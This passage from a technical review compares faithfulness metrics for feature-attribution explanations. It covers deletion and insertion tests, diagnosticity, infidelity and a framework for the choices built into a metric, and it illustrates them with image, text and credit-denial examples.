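Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the images agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values for the four real methods, with 100 pixels removed in the first two rows:

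| Metric | Mean fill | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding the edge filter raised the highest value to 0.48, because the images agreed better about the filter than about the real methods.

With values this low, a method's average score is a poor guide to how good its map of the next image will be. The averages were precise, since 10,000 images are enough to cancel most of the noise. Some of the disagreement between images may be real, because a method could explain pictures of frogs better than pictures of trucks.

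The averages still depended on details of the test. Under MoRF, gradient times input scored best with mean fill and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. LeRF roughly reversed the order, with the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last. An edge filter contains no information about the network, so its high rank clearly shows that something is wrong.

Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. Edge-like maps rank large areas of even colour lowest, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Maps with negative values rank the most negative pixels last, so LeRF removes those first. This seems to hurt mainly when the network is very confident. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 0.8, the signed methods did beat random removal. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset,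 and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

### Correlations across images can mislead

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) ran similar checks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each method's map of every photograph with several metrics and correlated the scores. With ResNet-50, different settings of the insertion test correlated at 0.76 to 0.94, and different settings of the deletion test at 0.85 to 0.96. But insertion and deletion correlated at −0.62 to −0.84, after an adjustment to make positive values indicate agreement. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways.

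These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare photographs and not maps. Here are invented scores for two maps of an easy photograph and two of a hard one:

| Photograph | Map | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Easy | B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Hard | A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Hard | B | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both tests rate map A above map B on both photographs, so they agree about the maps. But for either map, the easy photograph has the better insertion score and the worse deletion score, so the correlation between the scores across photographs is −1. This effect is probably large in the real study, because the maps explain the true label even for the quarter of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. For those photographs, the probability of the true label should be low throughout both tests.

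The high correlations between settings have the same problem. In the CIFAR-10 study, MoRF scores under the two fills correlated at 0.57 to 0.77 across images, yet a different attribution method scored best under each fill.

The average scores of the methods are better evidence that insertion and deletion disagree:

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 |
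| GradCAM | 0.492 | 0.165 |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion | 0.255 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.377 | 0.131 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.400 | 0.106 |

Across the six unblurred methods, the insertion and deletion rankings have a correlation of −0.66. RISE and GradCAM rank highest on insertion and lowest on deletion. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps improved their insertion score and made their deletion score about twice as bad, but changed their pointing game score by less than one percentage point. These differences are hard to explain if all three metrics measure the same property.

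### Telling a real attribution from a random one

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) looked for a way to choose between conflicting metrics for text. One of its examples is the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four attributions for this review, LIME's scored worst on sufficiency, a metric that keeps only the top-ranked words, and best on a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the predicted class changes.

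They score a metric by its diagnosticity, the probability that it recognises the more faithful of two attributions:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that attribution $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Nobody can be certain which of two attributions is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues pair the output of a real method with random numbers and assume that the real method is better. They prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability less than $\varepsilon$, the estimate of $D(F)$ is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

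They tested six metrics on two text classifiers, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. The table gives the average diagnosticity over three datasets, in per cent.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top-ranked words | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the top-ranked words | 73.6 | 75.1 |
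| Monotonicity | Whether adding more important words raises the probability more | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation | Whether removing a more important word lowers the probability more | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Fraction of words | How few words have to go to change the class | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Top word | Whether removing one word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Most of the failures in the last row are ties, which is why it looks far worse than guessing. Removing a single word rarely changes the predicted class, so both attributions usually get a score of 0. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per text, compared with one run per word (87 on average) for monotonicity and correlation.

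However, telling real attributions from random numbers should be easier than telling two reasonable methods apart, and even comprehensiveness fails to do it in about a quarter of the pairs. A metric can also pass this test without measuring faithfulness. If real methods tend to mark words like "amazingly", a rule that rewards emotional words will score those methods above random numbers on film reviews without running the model. The test may also favour comprehensiveness, because one of the real methods scores each word by the drop in probability when that word is removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

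The size of $\varepsilon$ is also unknown. The top three metrics for BERT are within 3.4 points of each other, so a few mislabelled pairs in every hundred could change their order.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used diagnosticity to improve the metrics. They object that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all top-ranked words alike and feed the model sentences with words missing. Their soft versions keep every word but randomly set part of its vector (the list of numbers that represents it) to zero, and how much depends on the word's attributed importance. Average diagnosticity rose from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency.

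The improved metrics did not settle which method is best. DeepLIFT beat random numbers more often than the other four methods under soft comprehensiveness, but it was second to last under the hard version. The results also raise a question about diagnosticity itself, because the hard versions score only about half as high here as in Chan and colleagues' study. Zhao and Aletras used partly different datasets, models and attribution methods. They also set negative drops to zero. This creates ties, which count as failures and may be why some scores are below 50%.

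A better comparison would use two explanations that both look sensible, only one of which fits the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct such pairs for the written explanations of language models. They edit what a model treats as fact, mostly by adding information to its prompt. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version. All seven metrics in the study often failed to beat a random baseline. The result doesn't carry over directly to feature attributions, but it suggests that comparison with random numbers is an easy test.

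### Three metrics and one small model

Noise can't be the only cause of disagreement, because metrics can contradict each other even when every number is exact. Infidelity measures how well an attribution $a$ predicts the effect of changing the input $x$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(a^\top I - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

To measure infidelity, the tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the input. The attribution $a$ predicts that the model's output will drop by $a^\top I$, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower values are better.

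Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the set $R$ of top-ranked features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output falls when these features are removed, and low sufficiency is good because it means these features alone keep the output high.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare the three metrics on a model with four features that are either on or off. All four are on in the input to be explained, and the output is 20. Switching features off gives these outputs:

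| Features still on | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The next table scores three attributions. $R$ contains the two highest-ranked features, and infidelity switches off one feature at a time.

| Attribution | $R$ | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
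|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A has zero infidelity because its scores equal the drops in output from switching off each feature. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives an output of 7, so B has the best. Infidelity therefore ranks A above B, but sufficiency reverses that order. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank B and C differently.

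Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. One constructed case is enough to meet this definition, so meeting it does not show how often real metrics disagree. But noise and unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the disagreement in this case, because the outputs are exact and every combination of on and off is a legitimate input.

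Infidelity can even rank the same two attributions differently depending on which features are changed together. If we switch off the features in neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 1) instead of singly, the infidelity of B is 113.25 and that of C is 107.25, so C now beats B, although B was better before. Sarpong and Commey explain that for any given distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to the model's responses. The choice of distribution therefore largely determines which attribution scores best.

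### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe each such metric as a combination of three choices. The tester decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one score:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution of the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these scores. Eight published metrics can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

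| Metric | Comparison with the original input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A random change | The attribution predicts the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | A random group of features replaced | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
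| AOPC | Top features altered in growing numbers | The output falls | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to the top features | The output moves either way | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored in growing numbers | The output is high | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | The output stays put | Average |

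Small differences in the table can change the sign of a score. Suppose altering the top feature raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.9. A metric that measures the drop in output gives −0.3, while one that measures the absolute change gives +0.3.

The scheme covers only metrics that run one fixed model on different inputs. ROAR falls outside it because the tester trains new models, as Shanklin and colleagues note. The pointing game doesn't fit either, since it never uses the model's output.

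Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone isn't enough to choose between the metrics. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a set of highlighted words doesn't specify a claim. Take again the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." and suppose that either "great" or "liked" is enough for the model to call it positive. Highlighting only "great" is right if it means that this word is enough for the prediction, but wrong if it means that the prediction depends on this word, since "liked" would also be enough. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second, so neither score is informative until someone decides what the highlighting means.

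### What a credit-denial notice settles

Sometimes a concrete use determines that decision. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with the Shapley value, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved customer. The Shapley value divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the lender gives those with the largest shares as its reasons.

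Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the same notice as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that follows it has in effect adopted a metric, so one can ask what justifies the choices built into that metric. They examine two of these choices, the reference profile and the Shapley weighting, and leave for future work how to define a favourable response and how to combine the results.

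The reference profile can change which reason ranks first. Suppose each year of credit history below the reference adds 0.2 to the risk score, and each 10 percentage points of credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) above the reference adds 0.5. The applicant has 3 years of history and 70% utilisation.

| Reference profile | Share of credit history | Share of utilisation |
|---|---|---|
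| Barely approved: 5 years, 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Excellent: 15 years, 40% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting. The notice explains why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. The regulation's official interpretation also gives the example of comparing an applicant with people who only just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile. The case is good but not conclusive, because the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants.

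The setting doesn't specify how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the risk score, only if both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk from fixing only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
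| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting the utilisation figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. If that figure was misreported, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking by the last column doesn't always work, however. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, fixing only one would change nothing, so both would score zero. The regulation doesn't resolve this, since a lender need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the aim of helping applicants is a reason to favour the factors they could usefully correct. A bank that uses the Shapley weighting would have to argue that avoiding double counting matters more than helping applicants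 in this way.

### Measurement error, different targets or an incomplete concept

Measurement error may explain some of the disagreement, but better design has not removed it. If the metrics are meant to measure the same quantity and some measure it badly, improving them should bring their results closer together. Some results support this. ROAD's noisy linear fill made rankings with and without retraining agree much better. In the CIFAR-10 study, part of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF came from how LeRF handles negative values, which a tester could change. However, MoRF and LeRF still gave unrelated rankings on Food-101 with ROAD's fill, and hard and soft comprehensiveness still give conflicting results for DeepLIFT.

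The second explanation is that the metrics measure different things, so better measurement cannot make them agree. The four-feature model proves that this is possible, because its measurements cannot be improved. The blurred maps suggest that it also happens with real networks, since blurring improved insertion scores but worsened deletion scores. This evidence is less conclusive, because insertion scores depend heavily on unfamiliar images, which are themselves a source of error.

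Shanklin and colleagues offer the third explanation, that the concept of faithfulness is incomplete. This is compatible with the metrics having different targets, and it explains why there are several. If the concept is incomplete, the right target depends on what people use the explanation for, so researchers should not look for one that is correct everywhere. The two readings of a highlighted word and the three defensible attributions for the rent formula are good evidence for this view.

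Their argument that researchers share one basic concept of faithfulness is less convincing. The scheme includes only metrics that score explanations by the model's outputs on altered inputs, so the eight metrics were bound to share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to metrics of the kind they studied, so researchers may still disagree more deeply about the concept.

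The most likely explanation therefore depends on which metrics disagree. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things, so a conflict between them needn't mean that either is faulty. Disagreement is harder to interpret when two deletion tests differ only in the fill value. If one fill distorts the network's output, the difference is an error. But the fill can also be part of the question. For example, comparing a loan applicant with a barely approved customer answers a different question from comparing them with an excellent one. Shanklin and colleagues likewise allow that the choice of reference can be either a source of error or part of the question, depending on the setting. None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement in published comparisons each cause explains.

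### What reporting checklists require

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

1. The model, its training and the exact output to be explained
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing or clipping of the map
3. The reference input or distribution
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
5. The path or sampling scheme
6. Which axioms the method satisfies
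7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. The result of at least one sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
9. At least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability
10. The known weaknesses that apply in this setting

If two studies find different methods best, readers can use items 1 to 5 to check whether the studies explained the same output and used the same reference. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking these points, and then the approximation error, before concluding that two attribution methods really disagree.

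The ninth item is the weakest, because a study that reports a single faithfulness metric can pick the most flattering one. Sarpong and Commey themselves write elsewhere in the survey that no single metric should be authoritative and that studies should report disagreements between several. Stability scores can also mislead. Max-sensitivity, for example, is the largest change in the attribution when the input changes slightly, so a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score.

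The checklist also covers the attribution method in more detail than the metric, whose settings can matter just as much. Tomsett and colleagues partly fill this gap by recommending that developers compare each new metric directly with older ones, test different implementations of it and look for ways to trick it, as the edge filter tricked LeRF. Shanklin and colleagues would add a justification for the choices inside the metric. For a deletion score, that means stating the fill value, the order of removal and the number of steps, and explaining why a fall in the output under those conditions matters to whoever will use the explanation.
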